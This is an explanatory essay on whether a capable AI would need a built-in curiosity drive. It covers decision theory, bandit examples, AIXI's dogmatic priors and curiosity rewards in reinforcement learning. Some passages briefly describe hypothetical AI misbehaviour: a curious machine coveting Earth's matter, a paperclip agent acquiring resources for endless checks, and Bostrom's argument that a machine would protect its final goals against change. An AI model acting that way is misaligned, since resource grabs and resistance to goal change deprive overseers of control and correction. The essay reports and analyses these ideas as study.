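# Would a learning machine want to learn, or must it be fed its data until learning pays off?

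## The question and the distinctions it depends on

In machine learning, a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to data instead of following rules that a programmer has written out in full. Many of these programs take whatever data people give them. Others act in a game, in a simulation or through a robot's body, and their actions determine what they observe next. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have built programs of this second kind that seek out novelty. A separate debate is about whether a machine far more capable than people would have to seek it too. The answer has some practical importance, because if nothing can learn a great deal without its own motive to learn, then anyone who builds a very capable machine also gives it at least one want that its users did not ask for.

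### An argument on a mailing list

An early instance of the dispute took place in September 2000 on the Extropians list, an email forum for people who expected technology to remake the human condition. A participant writing as Zero Powers had asked why an artificial intelligence would want to be friendly to people. In its position, he said, he would rather be out exploring than working on their puny problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) that this was how an evolved human would feel. He argued that nobody can infer the actions of a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any person's, from their own intuitions about goals.

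Michael Lorrey joined in the same day. He assumed that any superintelligence would have "a characteristic curiosity", as humans, dolphins and apes do. He also predicted that the first one would borrow heavily from the human mind, since that was the only design known to work and programmers hate to start from nothing. Yudkowsky replied that Lorrey had cited a bunch of evolved organisms and that nothing followed. That seems right, because dolphins, apes and people all came out of natural selection, so they are weak evidence about minds with another origin. Lorrey's point about programmers is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what designers will choose to copy, and Yudkowsky granted that he took a lot from the human mind himself, though not blindly.

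That evening Zero Powers went further, writing that a superintelligence without curiosity "would be impossible to engineer", because without some internal motivation to seek knowledge "all its knowledge would have to be force-fed". Yudkowsky agreed that the machine would seek knowledge, in order to grant human wishes better. But he disagreed if Zero Powers meant that it would feel a surge of pleasure at every new solar system. He thought minds in general need only goals and the ability to model reality, not pleasure.

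The subject came up again on September 30, after Emlyn O'Regan (2000) had imagined a machine whose built-in reward for satisfying its curiosity leads it to covet the Earth's matter for a bigger brain. Yudkowsky replied that curiosity is a reasonable subgoal of friendliness and does not need "independent motive force". O'Regan asked how that could work in a seed AI, a program designed to improve itself. Yudkowsky explained that curiosity is necessary for thinking and discovery, which make a mind more efficient at manipulating reality, and that a more efficient mind can be more efficiently friendly. On this account, subgoals are regularities in plans, "useful way-stations" to the state the machine really wants, and are not desirable in themselves. Two days later Zero Powers correctly observed that the same efficiency would serve an unfriendly machine just as well, though this does not refute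 Yudkowsky's reasoning.

These messages give three accounts of how a machine could come to know a great deal. It could have a built-in drive to find things out. It could have a derived motive, seeking knowledge because it helps the machine get something else it wants. Or people could supply the data, and the machine would seek nothing. Zero Powers presented supplied data as the absurd result of leaving out the drive. Yudkowsky replaced the drive with the derived motive and did not consider whether supplying the data might work.

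All three accounts have had defenders since. Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist, wrote in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (2005) that an AI without curiosity "just lies in the crib and dribbles". A reader makes a more careful case for the drive in a comment on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, an essay by Nate Soares, later Yudkowsky's co-author. The reader grants that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behaviour, but argues that it first has to become one, and that a drive supplies extra reward on the way there. Another reader defends supplied data, arguing that people have already recorded so much of their own exploring, errors included, that a neural network may not have to do any of its own. In *The athymhormic AI*, Smigrodzki (2005) drew an analogy with athymhormia, a neurological disorder in which patients lose the motivation even to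 eat, yet show essentially normal intelligence when someone prompts them verbally. Smigrodzki expected the first useful general AI to be at least mildly athymhormic.

### Data that arrives and data an agent goes to get

Force-fed data here means data that others choose and a training process applies, regardless of what the system itself would have sought. Pretraining is the clearest example. In this stage, a language model, a program that produces text by predicting it, learns from a large collection of text that it did not choose. Software takes a passage from the collection and has the model assign probabilities to the next fragment of text. It measures how far those probabilities are from what the passage contains, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the same error would be slightly smaller next time. The software then repeats the process with another passage,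 and ordinarily the model's outputs have no influence on which passage that is.

Training changes a system in this position whether or not it has any desire to learn. In *The Resource Frame*, Eric Drexler (2026), an engineer who writes on the future of AI, points out that training keeps the parameter settings that reduce error on the tasks, and that the objective does not include the system's own persistence. He argues likewise that training a program to win a game by playing it does not train it to "want" to play often, or at all. This is what he expects by default, though he allows that learning through interaction, or from records of human behaviour, can still produce a system that acts on goals.

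An agent is a system that chooses actions, including actions that determine what it observes next. Agents are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which the training process produces a number, called a reward, and uses it to alter the agent so that some behaviour becomes more likely. Despite the name, a reward is not necessarily something the agent wants. A reward that depends on results in the task, such as points in a game or a correct answer, is called extrinsic.

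An agent whose actions affect its observations must choose whether to explore, a choice that no pretrained text predictor faces. Exploring means acting to learn something, even though this forgoes the best result now known. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, retells the textbook example of a row of levers that pay unknown amounts, with too little time to pull them all. A sensible player tries some of them, learns how much the payments vary, and then stays with one. The early pulls are justified by the value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to do if it learns something before it chooses. With one pull left, that value is zero because the agent has no later choice that the knowledge could improve.

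An agent can explore without making any such estimate. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, a program usually takes the best action it knows, but in a small fraction of cases it takes a random one. The reader of Soares's essay who favours supplied data calls this about the dumbest exploration possible and notes that it works surprisingly well. Such an agent gathers its own data, and training uses the results, but the agent has neither a drive to learn nor a derived motive for learning. Controlling one's observations is therefore a weaker property than seeking knowledge.

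### What "intrinsic" means to psychologists and to programmers

Much of the later research borrows the term "intrinsic motivation" from psychology. Richard Ryan and Edward Deci define it as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfaction rather than for some separable consequence", and in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan start from this definition. Extrinsic motivation covers everything a person does for an outcome separate from the activity. The Center for Self-Determination Theory, in *Intrinsic Motivation*, includes feeling in its definition, where the main reward of an intrinsically motivated activity is the interest or enjoyment of doing it.

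Oudeyer and Kaplan, who work on robots that develop skills as infants do, use three children doing homework to distinguish "intrinsic" from "internal", two terms that are easily confused. The first child works to avoid punishment by his parents, so his motive is external and extrinsic. The second works because he believes it will get him the job he dreams of. His motive is internal, because nobody is pressing him, but still extrinsic, because he does the homework for the job. Only the third child, who enjoys finding things out and finds a mathematics problem as much fun as a video game, has an intrinsic motive. Yudkowsky's wish-granting machine resembles the second child, because its motive for learning is internal but extrinsic.

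Philosophers say that something has final value for an agent if the agent pursues it for its own sake, and instrumental value if the agent pursues it because it leads to something else the agent values. The dream job has final value for that child, or is closer to something that does, while the homework has only instrumental value for him. An activity can have both kinds of value, since a pupil may want the grade and also like the subject.

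Andrew Barto, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and Özgür Şimşek argued in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2005) that we can describe a machine as motivated to learn. The obvious objection is that a reinforcement learner works for a reward that its designers define, which looks like a clear case of extrinsic motivation. Barto and Şimşek reply by examining where reward comes from. In the standard diagram, a "critic" in the environment sends the agent a number as its reward. In an animal, the critic is inside the head, where the brain turns a pat or a meal into a reward signal. On this view, all reward is internal, so the critic's location cannot distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic motivation.

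Extrinsic and intrinsic reward can be distinguished by purpose. Extrinsic reward comes from a function designed for one problem, such as playing backgammon or dispatching elevators, while intrinsic reward comes from a function meant to help with a wide class of problems. In practice, the functions researchers use for intrinsic reward compute it from the agent's own state of knowledge, such as its surprise or improvement. The term "intrinsic reward" is most useful in this narrower sense.

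Their experiment tested such a reward in a simulated playroom, a five-by-five grid with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey. The monkey cried out if the bell rang while the room was dark and the music was on, and only that cry brought extrinsic reward. One version of the agent also received intrinsic reward whenever the light or sound changed noticeably, in proportion to its prediction error, the gap between what its model predicted and what it observed. After ringing the bell by accident, this agent would ring it repeatedly until it could predict the result. By then the reward had dwindled and the agent moved on, a change that Barto and Şimşek call "boredom" (their quotation marks). Another version was rewarded for improvement in its models of its own skills. This is close to rewarding learning progress, the rate at which prediction error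 falls with experience.

Neither version succeeded at the task. The surprise reward did not help the agent reach the monkey, and weighting it heavily slowed the agent down. Barto and Şimşek tried the improvement reward in a simpler playroom, where the agent had only the music to master. It helped early on but later became a distraction. They argue that a single task is the wrong measure, because the benefit of curiosity should appear in skills the agent can reuse on later problems. They may well be right, but their experiment does not test this.

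The agent in the playroom doesn't need to enjoy anything, and this is where the two uses of "intrinsic" differ. A psychologist could object that an agent which rings a bell to collect a surprise bonus is working for a separable consequence, the bonus. Oudeyer and Kaplan concede that a definition by separable consequences risks being circular. They turn to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who traced exploration to properties such as novelty, surprise and incongruity, all of which depend on comparing one piece of information with another. On their definition, a motivation to seek surprising situations, whatever they contain, is intrinsic, but a motivation to seek food is not, even though hunger is internal. This makes the term usable for robots by dropping the enjoyment that psychologists had put at its centre.

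### Three things that go by the name of curiosity

"Curiosity" also has several meanings, and Soares distinguishes three in his essay. The first is a set of behaviours that help in figuring out the world, such as noticing a surprise, attending to it, and staying with it until an explanation turns up. The second is the drive through which evolution produced those behaviours in humans. The third is something people value for its own sake, as part of what makes life fun. Soares separates them to argue that a machine's need for the behaviours does not imply that it will value curiosity as an end.

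A curiosity drive, in a machine or an animal, is a built-in or acquired tendency to seek information without first working out its use. A machine can acquire one without anyone writing it into the program. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* allows that an AI rewarded early on for random exploration might develop its own instincts about what is worth investigating, but expects them to differ from the human emotion. A drive also differs from a final value because someone can have it and wish to be rid of it, as a person might with the urge to open every phone notification.

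Different reasons for learning can look the same from outside. A comment under Soares's essay describes an agent that has learned to take the best possible actions in an uncertain world. A naive observer might credit it with a curiosity drive, but it values information only for its use, and it would decline to investigate in just those cases where the observer expected it to. Those cases are therefore the ones to examine when trying to tell a curiosity drive from an interest in useful information.

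### Taking the benefits away

Suppose a student is reading a history of Rome for an exam, and the university cancels the exam. If she stops reading, she was probably reading for the grade, and if she continues, something besides the grade was motivating her. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), an account of Deci's early work, uses reading as an example of an activity that people do either for a reward or because the content interests them. The two kinds of reader may behave identically while the reward is on offer. The removal test applies the same idea to machines by taking away the benefits of learning and checking whether the agent still seeks to learn. An agent with only a derived motive should stop, while one with a drive should continue, at least for a while. The test doesn't apply to a system that learns only from data it is given, because that system was never seeking anything.

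The later use for a fact has to be removed from the agent's point of view. An agent that still assigns some probability to using the fact later has an instrumental reason to keep looking, whatever the experimenter intended. A trained agent may also keep looking out of something like habit, because training has ended and nothing remains to change its behaviour. In that case, continued searching shows that the tendency persists without its benefits, not that the agent values knowledge.

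Psychologists have studied the human version of this question for decades, and their results suggest that what people do without a reward depends partly on the rewards they received before. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* describes two founding studies that used activities participants already did willingly, including puzzles, newspaper headlines and drawing. After the experimenters rewarded one group and then withdrew the reward, that group did less than people who had never received one. *The brain correlates of the effects of monetary and verbal rewards* reports that effort likewise fell after payment stopped, but that people praised for their competence engaged more after the praise ended. A person who stops when the pay stops may therefore have been interested before anyone paid. The same problem arises in testing trained agents, because all of them have a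 history of reward.

Persistence can also mislead. *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory*, the Center for Self-Determination Theory's guide to a questionnaire on enjoyment and related feelings, cites a 1991 study by Ryan, Richard Koestner and Deci in which people whose self-esteem was at stake kept working when they were free to stop. How long they continued was unrelated to how much they said they enjoyed it. The guide says the correlation between what people report and what they do is often modest, around 0.4, and advises researchers to be confident of intrinsic motivation only where free choice and reported enjoyment go together. *On what motivates us*, a review of this research, calls intrinsic motivation "inherently unobservable".

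For a machine, self-report is weaker evidence than behaviour. A language model can write fluently about the pleasure of discovery because people have written about it at length, and Soares warns against assuming that a machine has emotions because it is good at predicting how people talk about theirs. If an agent keeps seeking information after the benefits are removed, it has a drive to do so, or a habit with the same effect. The removal test cannot show whether the agent also has anything like the interest that keeps the student reading.

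## A planner that learns only because it wants something else

On the Extropians list, Yudkowsky argued that a machine would seek knowledge because knowledge would help it grant wishes. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, gives this derived motive an exact form. It applies to a planner, meaning an agent that predicts what each available action would lead to and takes the one with the highest expected payoff. For such an agent, the value of an observation is

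E[max over actions, after the observation] − max over actions of E[payoff without it]

where E means an expected value, the average over all the cases the planner considers possible, weighted by how probable it thinks they are. In the first term, the planner sees the result and then takes the best action given that result. In the second, it takes a single action without knowing what it would have seen.

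Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, quotes a 1931 example from Hosiasson, a Polish logician. A photographer must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday for pictures that he can take only in fine weather. If a forecast of rain would keep him at home, hearing the forecast before he decides has some value. If he would go anyway, perhaps because his sister lives there, the same action is best with or without the forecast, so the formula gives it a value of zero. The formula has no term for the pleasure of knowing what the weather will be.

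### Why free information never hurts a planner

The British statistician I. J. Good proved in a three-page note in 1967 that this difference is never negative when the observation is free. The proof, which Torsell sets out, is short. Let A be the action the planner would take without looking. If it looks and then takes A regardless, it does exactly as well on average as if it had not looked, because looking cost nothing and changed nothing. But the planner doesn't have to take A. For each possible result it can take whichever action is best given that result, and this is at least as good as A, because A is still among the options. A payoff that is at least as large for every result is also at least as large on average. If P(e) is the probability of result e, and U(a|e) is the expected payoff of action a given that result, then

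Σ P(e) × max U(a|e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × U(a|e)

where the sums run over results and the maxima over actions. The left side is strictly larger if there is some chance of a result that would make another action better than A.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow explain the inequality with a tax analogy. A government that wants the highest total income can choose one tax regime for the whole United States or give each state the regime that works best there. The second scheme can't do worse, because every state does at least as well under it. The states correspond to possible observations, and a planner that looks first can choose a different action for each observation.

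Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who died in 1930, proved this before Good did. He left a two-page proof among his papers, which a journal eventually printed as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, presents the theorem as an answer to why it is better to know something than nothing. The theorem gives a reason that holds even for an agent that doesn't value knowledge as an end in itself.

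When a fact could not change any decision and looking at it carries no penalty, its value is exactly zero. The planner is then indifferent between looking and not looking, so it might look anyway. An experimenter running the removal test should therefore remove every use for the fact and also attach a small penalty to looking. A pure planner won't accept the penalty, but an agent that gives knowledge final value may.

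### When the theorem fails

The theorem applies only when the observation is free. Ahmed and Salow count money, time and lost opportunities as costs, so the theorem does not imply that a writer should read everything on a subject before starting. Skyrms points out that the observation must also leave the situation unchanged. He gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up.

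The planner must also update by Bayes' rule, which determines how far each result should shift the probability of each hypothesis, and it must expect to do so. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner has good reason to skip the experiment, as does someone who draws the right conclusion but then always takes the worst available action.

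The standard model also assumes that no one else can react to what the planner learns. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that the model's agents are not transparent to one another. Suppose a buyer can have a used car inspected for free, but the seller watches her face as she hears the result. If the news is good, he raises the price, so she may do better if he sees her decline the inspection.

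Some planners would refuse a free look even without such a seller. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how good the news of taking them would be. Skyrms applies it to Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a fairly accurate predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the predictor first offers a look inside the opaque box, and is just as accurate about people who accept. A player who follows this theory knows that after looking he would take both boxes, whatever he saw. Accepting the look is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so he declines.

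Ahmed and Salow add a case about imprecise perception. A clock has one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions, and an observer can tell where the hand points only to within one position on either side. If it points to 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so her evidence favours "even" when the position is odd, and likewise "odd" when it is even. She can buy a bet on odd, a bet on even, or both, and each costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Without looking, she values each bet at 50 cents and buys neither. If she looks, she values the losing bet at 67 cents and buys it. A critic can object that a glance should make the middle position more probable than its neighbours, or that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that a supposed platitude should not depend on a disputed account of perception. The case seems less threatening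 for a machine that records its sensor's exact reading, because it can use that reading to allow for the error.

### Two levers

Most exploration takes time or means giving up some other reward, and this limits the theorem more than any of these puzzles do. Suppose a known lever gives a reward of 0.6 on each pull. With probability 0.3, a new lever gives 1 on every pull. Otherwise it gives 0 on every pull, so a single pull reveals which kind it is. The planner has a fixed number of pulls and wants the largest total reward.

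If the planner could inspect the new lever without pulling it, it would then use the better of the two levers and average 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 a pull. Without the inspection it would average 0.6, so the information adds an average of 0.12 to each remaining pull. But the planner can inspect the lever only by pulling it, and that trial brings 0.3 on average, which is 0.3 less than the known lever. Two later pulls would gain back only 0.24, while three would gain 0.36. The planner therefore tries the new lever only if it has at least four pulls left, including the trial.

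| Pulls left | Stay with the known lever | Try the new lever, then use the better one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.02 | −0.18 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.74 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.46 | +0.06 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.78 | +0.78 |

With three pulls left, the planner is right by its own standard not to try the new lever. But a short horizon is an obstacle if the aim is a machine that learns a great deal. Suppose a hundred planners play one after another, with three pulls each, and each can read the results of those before it. The first would lose 0.06 on average by trying the new lever. If it maximizes only its own total, it doesn't try it, and neither does any later planner, for the same reason. Together they collect 180. If the first had tried the new lever, their expected total would have been about 215.6. A program that starts afresh in each episode and counts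 only that episode's reward is in the same position.

Discounting, or giving later payoffs less weight, can have this effect even on a planner with endless pulls ahead. If each pull counts for 70 percent as much as the one before, all the later pulls together are worth about 2.3 present ones. A gain of 0.12 on each later pull then adds up to about 0.28, which is less than the 0.3 lost on the trial, so the planner never tries the lever. At 75 percent, the later pulls are worth 3 present ones and the gain is 0.36, so the planner tries the lever at once.

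The planner's prior, the set of probabilities it starts with, can also prevent the discovery. Let q be the probability that the new lever is good and n the number of pulls left. Trying the lever gains 0.4 on each of the n pulls with probability q and loses 0.6 once with probability 1 − q. It is worthwhile when 0.4qn is greater than 0.6(1 − q), or when n is greater than 1.5(1 − q)/q. If q is 0.3, the planner needs at least four pulls left. If q is 0.01, it needs at least 149. With that lower prior and 100 pulls left, the planner doesn't try the lever, so even if the lever is good, it collects 60 and never discovers that it could have had 100.

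Somebody else could correct this planner by pulling the lever once in front of it. When the lever paid, Bayes' rule would raise the probability from 0.01 to 1, using data the planner would never have sought itself. If q is 0, the demonstration fails too, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero. Nor would any number of remaining pulls make it worthwhile for the planner to try the lever.

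### An ideal agent that does not explore

AIXI, a planner that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, rules out no environment that a computer program could generate, so one might expect it to avoid the trap. It is a mathematical definition that no computer can run exactly. It gives each of these environments a starting probability above zero, updates by Bayes' rule, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward, counting later rewards for less. In the usual version, environments with shorter programs start with higher probabilities. But which programs are short depends on the language they are written in, and the theory leaves that choice open.

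Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much AIXI's behaviour depends on its prior. For any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as "always pull the left lever", they construct a "dogmatic" prior that gives a large share of the probability to one environment. As long as AIXI follows the rule, this environment produces just what AIXI's remaining beliefs would predict. The first time AIXI departs from the rule, the environment gives it zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell".

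Rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, and the construction includes a small threshold that they can choose. With a threshold of 0.1, the special environment gets 10/11 of the probability and everything else shares 1/11. Breaking the rule then has an expected value of at most 1/11 (about 0.09), even if all of AIXI's other beliefs assigned it the highest possible reward. While AIXI expects more than 0.1 from obeying, obeying is its only optimal choice. As long as it obeys, the special environment and the rest of its beliefs predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged.

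AIXI still assigns a nonzero probability to every environment in which breaking the rule would pay, but never enough to act on. Leike and Hutter describe a version that has to predict a sequence of bits and follows a rule that gets only a third of them right, which is worse than tossing a coin. Given a row of levers, AIXI can forever keep pulling any one that it expects to pay something. It learns to predict the results of only the actions it takes.

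The result has limits. AIXI breaks the rule if its prospects under the rule fall low enough, since it then has little to lose. In the bit-prediction task, an agent that maximizes only the next reward does well, because no threat about the future can deter it. Leike and Hutter also note that in ergodic environments, where no action closes off any part of the environment for good, a Bayesian planner learns to act optimally whatever its prior, provided it looks further and further ahead as time passes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) connects the problem to environments from which an agent cannot recover. This helps explain why the dogmatic planner's caution can be reasonable. Someone who believes that all unfamiliar mushrooms are deadly is right, given that belief, not to taste any, but the belief is wrong and prevents the tasting that would correct it.

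Leike and Hutter call their bad priors unnatural, but they report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. AIXI would never break the rule on its own, but their construction implies that an engineer could refute the special environment by forcing AIXI to break it once. That environment gives only zero reward after a departure, so any later reward above 0 would rule it out.

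Making the planner explore more than its own calculation recommends helps with the general problem. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever its prior. However, BayesExp has to take exploratory actions even when its own calculations show that they are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the result about dogmatic priors and suggests Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to the probability it assigns to each, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Another remedy is to reward the agent for novelty itself, which the next section discusses.

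### Why most goals make knowledge useful

These failures are compatible with Bostrom's claim that most agents would want a good deal of knowledge. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Better reasoning is one such aim, since it leads to better decisions, which make any goal more likely to be achieved. Bostrom argues that agents will value many kinds of information for the same reason. A machine that cared only about calculating the digits of pi would still have use for physics and engineering if they helped it build faster computers.

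Bostrom accepts that such a machine may sometimes have reasons not to learn. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. Learning takes time, and storing the results takes space. Some agents may have goals that involve not knowing certain things, or may benefit when others can see that they don't know. He gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He expects an agent to value cognitive improvement very highly in at least one special case, when its goals are nearly unlimited and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence.

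Stephen Omohundro, who wrote about these shared aims earlier, called them "basic drives". Bostrom finds the term misleading because it suggests an inner pull that a person might struggle to resist. He notes that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. A planner seeks information for the same kind of reason.

Learning for the sake of another goal can still look like an obsession. Bostrom describes an agent whose final goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check, repeatedly, that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each test adds less than the last, but if the agent has nothing better to do, it goes on testing and acquires more resources for further tests. It seeks this information only because some doubt about the paperclips remains, though an observer might conclude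 that it loves measurement. An experimenter running a removal test on this agent would have to remove that doubt, or give each check a penalty that outweighs its value to the agent.

### Information whose use nobody can foresee

The harder cases for a planner are those where it can't identify any possible use for the information. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* addresses this problem. Suppose someone notices a discoloured patch of dirt and has no reason to think it important. A curious person might dig anyway and find buried treasure. It seems that a machine that dug only when it had a purpose for digging would leave the patch alone.

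The essay replies that the person's impulse already contains an estimate of how useful investigating will be, because natural selection favoured animals that investigated the kinds of things that had tended to be worth investigating. People are very curious about a strange squawk in the bathroom, slightly curious about a discoloured patch of ground, and not at all curious about why their hand is still attached to their wrist. Another kind of mind could study past cases in which curiosity helped, form the general concept of information that proves useful for unforeseen reasons, and deliberately seek it. It might always investigate mysterious squawks, investigate odd patches only when this takes little effort, and adjust the policy as results come in. The textbook calculation adds up the benefits of knowing particular answers, but according to the essay, a mind with the general concept can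 instead estimate how often a whole class of observations has proved useful.

If one odd patch in 200 hides something worth 500, and digging costs 2, then digging returns 2.50 on average and is worth doing, even though the planner doesn't know what it will find. I think this is the right answer to the claim that no calculation could recommend such a search. The calculation assumes that the planner has a record of what happened when somebody dug. Human history has plenty of such cases, so a machine that has learned from human writing could start with such a record. A planner without one has to rely on its prior, and the levers example shows what an unlucky prior can do.

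The standing policy also makes the planner harder to distinguish from an agent with a curiosity drive. The planner may investigate an anomaly without first working out how the result would be useful, because investigating anomalies has helped before. But it should abandon the policy as its last useful decision approaches, or if the record shows that the policy has stopped helping, whereas a curiosity drive may persist in both cases.

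*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* then asks why a planner without a feeling of curiosity would add one to itself. It compares this to taking a drug that makes a person feel delighted whenever they open a car door. People already open car doors to get somewhere, such as a shop, and the delight would not improve their shopping. It might even interfere, if they stayed in the car park opening and closing the door. Likewise, a chess player can protect pawns without being fond of them, and one who was fond of them would probably lose more games. The essay adds that human curiosity is poorly matched to what is useful now. People long found Thor's anger a satisfying explanation of lightning, and students find mathematics dull even though it is far more useful.

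The lever example supports this argument as long as the planner's probabilities are accurate. With three pulls left, a liking for novelty worth 0.1 would be enough to make the planner try the new lever, at an average loss of 0.06 measured by its original goal, so it has no reason to want that liking. But suppose the planner has 50 pulls left and wrongly gives the lever a 0.01 chance of being good. It then estimates that trying the lever loses about 0.39. A liking for novelty worth 0.4 would make it try the lever anyway, and if the true chance is 0.3, the trial is worth 5.58 on average. The planner cannot discover this by calculation, because it would be calculating with the wrong probabilities. A designer who suspects that the planner's prior is poor therefore has a reason to install a curiosity drive, even though the planner has no reason to want one.

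### Getting there from nothing

All of this assumes that the planner is already capable. The reader of Soares's essay who defended the curiosity drive objected that a planner must first become capable. He expects powerful minds to have curiosity drives by default, because such drives let a system improve its models and abilities through free play.

The objection identifies a real gap. To work out the value of information, a planner needs a list of possible results, a probability for each, an idea of what it would do after each one, and an estimate of how well that would go. A system at the start of its training has none of these or only crude versions, so it cannot rely on planning what to learn as its way of learning to plan. Yudkowsky's account of the derived motive explains how a capable machine might go on learning, but it assumes the knowledge that made the machine capable.

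That does not make a drive necessary, because a system can get its first knowledge in other ways. Random actions produce some, as the epsilon-greedy rule shows, and force-fed data can supply much more. Training on task reward alone may also produce curious behaviour without a programmed drive, a possibility discussed in a later section. Each machine also doesn't have to start from nothing. Another reader of Soares's essay compares a robot cat with a kitten, which has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into its skull. Engineers can copy a trained network into every new robot, so at most one robot needs to go through anything like a kitten's period of play.

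The same reader also suggests that a group of machines can explore without any of them being curious. Each machine could commit to a different hypothesis and act on it until it succeeds or fails, while the group pools the results. This is Thompson sampling spread across many machines. Each machine sticks to its own hypothesis, and the group explores because its designers arranged it that way.

The objection is stronger as a prediction about what designers will do than as a claim about what is possible. If a drive makes training faster or more reliable, many designers will use one, and it won't matter that the planner would have no reason to add it later. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* says that an AI that began with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation if it could. That is plausible if the drive is only an urge, like the urge to open every phone notification,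 but less so if finding things out has by then become one of the system's final goals. Bostrom argues that an agent ordinarily has reason to keep its present final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. By that reasoning, a machine that had come to value discovery for its own sake would want to protect that motive, even if a calculation could do the same job more efficiently.

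## Programs rewarded for learning something new

A designer who distrusts an agent's expectations can give it an intrinsic reward for checking them. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, described an early example, the program Dyna-Q+, in 1990. Its bonus for a situation grew with the time since the agent's last visit, so the agent went back to check places it had neglected (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022, *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*).

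In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, published two papers that based the reward on prediction. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) says that one paper rewarded the agent for its model's errors and the other for the model's improvement. Much of the later research concerns the difference between the two.

### A reward for being wrong

An agent rewarded for prediction error has two parts that learn. The policy chooses actions, and the model predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. After each action, the software measures the model's error and uses it as the policy's reward. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the same error next time, and the policy to favour actions that lead to large errors.

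Suppose an observation consists of two numbers. The model predicts 0.2 and 0.5, and the agent observes 0.6 and 0.2. The squared differences are 0.16 and 0.09, and the reward is their sum, 0.25. After some practice, the model predicts 0.5 and 0.3 in the same place, and the reward for going there falls to 0.02. To get a larger reward again, the agent has to go somewhere that its model still predicts badly. If the game also gives points, the designer multiplies the intrinsic reward by a chosen weight and adds it to the points.

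All this assumes that a large error comes from inexperience, but Burda and colleagues list other causes. The event may be random. The model may lack information it needs or be too simple to predict the event. Training may also fail to find good predictions that the model could in principle make. The policy receives the same kind of number in every case, so it can't distinguish errors that more experience would reduce from those it wouldn't.

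### Noise, patterns and progress

The standard example of the problem is a television showing static. Suppose an agent can watch one of three screens. The first shows static, the second shows a pattern the agent can learn, and the third shows a pattern it has already mastered.

| | Static | Learnable pattern | Mastered pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at first viewing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Error at second viewing | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
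| Error at third viewing | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Total reward for error | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Total reward for progress | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for error does best by watching the static, and the advantage grows with every viewing, because the pattern gets easier and the static doesn't. An agent rewarded for learning progress watches the pattern and leaves once it has mastered it. The formula for learning progress is

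LP = average error over n earlier attempts − average error over the n latest attempts

With n = 1, the reward for the pattern is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 at the second viewing and 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 at the third.

Averaging is necessary because errors on real noise vary. If the errors are 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9, comparing the first two shows an apparent gain of 0.4, although the agent has learned nothing. With n = 2, both averages are 1.0 and the progress is zero. Both averages must also come from the same kind of situation. Otherwise an agent could switch from the static to the mastered pattern, reduce its error from 1.0 to 0, and get a large reward without learning anything.

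Progress on any one pattern also runs out. With n = 1, the rewards add up to the first error minus the last, which is at most 1.0 for the learnable pattern, however often the agent watches it. This limit disappears if the designer rewards gains without subtracting losses, because an agent that forgot the pattern could earn the reward again by relearning it.

Oudeyer and Kaplan used learning progress as the reward for a robot dog, which they described with Verena Hafner in 2007. Ady and colleagues report that the dog shifted its own learning across progressively more difficult situations. The table suggests why a reward for progress would do this. The robot gets no reward for a task it has mastered, or for one so hard that its errors stay high. It gets the most reward from tasks it can currently learn, and those change as it learns.

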